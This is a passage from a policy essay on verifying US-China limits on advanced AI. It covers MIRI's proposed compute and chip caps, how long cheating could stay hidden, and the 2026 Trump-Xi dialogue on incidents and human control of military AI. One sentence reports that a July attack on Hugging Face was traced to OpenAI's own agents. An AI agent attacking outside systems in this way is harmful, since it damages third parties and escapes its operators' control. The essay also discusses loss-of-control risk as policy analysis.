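| Tests before release | Results, if both use the same tests | Models that a company uses only internally |
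| Limits on training | Large data centres, chips and electricity use | Small hidden sites and better algorithms |
| A full pause | All of the above, plus visits to laboratories | Research on paper or on a few chips |

The lowest level is easier to agree on than to verify. Both countries already belong to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspection system. A ban on using AI to make these weapons could rest on the same shared interest in keeping them from terrorists. It would also leave both sides just as able to compete, so the size of the gap should hardly affect negotiations.

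Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe what the top of the list might require. They work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably be catastrophic. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a group of countries that:

- banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations
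- approved and monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations
- kept every group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility
- banned research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier.

The limit on chips is meant to make secret training slow. If each chip performs a quadrillion useful calculations a second, a hidden group of 16 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, took around four times that many, so the agreement would forbid training even a model like R1, though existing models could stay in use.

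Better algorithms are the main way around these limits. MIRI estimates that the computing needed for a given capability has been falling at least 16-fold a year. If that continued, a company could do with 10²⁴ calculations next year what takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ today, without breaking the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research. Inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than a data centre, so the proposal relies partly on whistleblowers and spies.

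Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. If both countries must stop at the same training limit, having nine times as many chips as a rival gives a country little advantage in training. They accept this loss because they think a US pause alone would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a joint pause would probably last only a couple of years before another country reached the same level, unless the agreement covered everyone.

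Coe and Vaynman's problem applies to AI. A complete list of data centres would show inspectors where to look, but it would also give saboteurs a list of targets. Inspectors in American laboratories might learn methods that would help Chinese companies catch up. China has fewer methods to hide from the United States, but it might not want Washington to know exactly how short of chips it is. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could report how a company uses the chips without revealing its model, but engineers still have to develop devices that both countries would trust.

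Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The experiment let the two governments find out whether the instruments worked without having to trust each other first. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar test to see whether chip records and electricity meters correctly show the size of a training run when that size is already known.

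### How long cheating could stay hidden

A wide gap may allow the leader to accept slower or less intrusive inspections, because it could discover cheating late and still be ahead. If both countries agreed to pause completely but China secretly continued at full speed, a United States with a seven-month lead could miss the cheating for five months and still be two months ahead. With no lead, it would fall behind after one undetected month.

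A wide gap does not help the laggard in the same way as the leader. If the United States cheated for five months, its lead would grow from seven months to 12. China would therefore need strong inspections in American laboratories, which hold the most valuable secrets. Agreements near parity require faster inspections, but both sides have the same need for them.

How thorough the inspections must be also depends on why countries race. RAND published a paper in 2026 on a prisoner's dilemma in the AI race, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. An agreement in that situation needs a punishment for cheating as well as inspections. Suppose a country that cheats gains one unit a month until its rival finds out, then loses half a unit a month for the rest of a two-year agreement. It gains overall only if the cheating stays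 hidden for more than eight months.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in any major power's interests. It makes war and loss of control more likely, they say, and the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. They think cooperation could bring most of the same benefits with much less risk. If they are right, and governments can be persuaded of it, the main remaining reason to race is the fear that the other side will. Inspections could then be enough to sustain an agreement without much punishment for violations, as in the stable mutual pause that some models allow when the two sides are level.

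The US and Chinese governments have not accepted this view, and which game they are playing depends on what they believe. A government that thinks winning is worth a 15 percent risk of catastrophe will treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are correct.

The starting gap might matter little in a long agreement. A seven-month gap is about 6 percent of the ten-year delay in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. The gap would matter mostly at the beginning, when the two countries had to settle whether China could catch up during the slowdown. Keeping both countries in the agreement through several changes of government and many advances in algorithms would be the harder problem.

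### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks are still a long way from limits of this kind. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Two months later, the Chinese business publication Caixin still called it the China-US AI dialogue in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The name could matter if a later agreement had to define which systems it covered.

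On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was still no public explanation of who would run the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. A government can warn its rival only about incidents it has heard of and understood, and after the July attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took six days to trace it to its own agents.

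Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a person's involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no particular limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The idea partly extended a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

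Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Verifying compliance would be very hard. A system that waits for an officer's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a few lines of software, and an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds provides little control. The understanding may still be useful as a statement of what both leaders consider reckless.

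Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue in September. The next session was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site udn in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it remains unclear whether it took place.

None of these steps limits how capable either country's AI may become or requires either side to give up any of its position, so they are only a weak test of whether parity or a wide gap makes real limits easier to negotiate. On 8 September, before the agreement, Bessent had rejected a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. His objection concerns trust and verification more than the size of the lead. Similarly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic thinks a pause would require leading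 laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to confirm that the others had stopped.

### What brought them to the table

The size of the gap does not explain why the talks began in 2026. The United States had been about seven months ahead on average since 2023, and the gap was still moderate when the two governments agreed to the dialogue. A moderate gap might have been necessary for the talks, but it had existed for years without leading to them.

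Fear of an accident better explains the subject of the talks. Ten days before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risk. An incident channel is also an obvious response to the July attack on Hugging Face. But the attack can't be the whole explanation, since the Center for American Progress describes the dialogue as a follow-up to the leaders' summit in May, two months earlier.

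Trade had given the two governments a reason to keep meeting. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the first AI talks took place during economic and trade consultations, and udn reports that officials prepared the November session through the same trade mechanism. Each government could hurt the other economically, the United States through tariffs and chip controls and China through rare earths. Their other negotiations in 2026 included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a truce that runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

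This leverage had limits. Before leaving for Shenzhen, Trump said he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and US media reported that he had put off tougher chip restrictions. But his government still announced its new rule on overseas data centres three days before the meeting, and Xi met him anyway. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together. Beijing was evidently willing to discuss AI while Washington was trying to keep China behind, at least as long as the talks didn't require China to stop catching up.

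Most likely, trade talks provided the opportunity and the incidents made AI urgent enough to include. The dialogue is therefore fragile, because a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it even if both governments still feared an accident. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their trade truce was due to expire.
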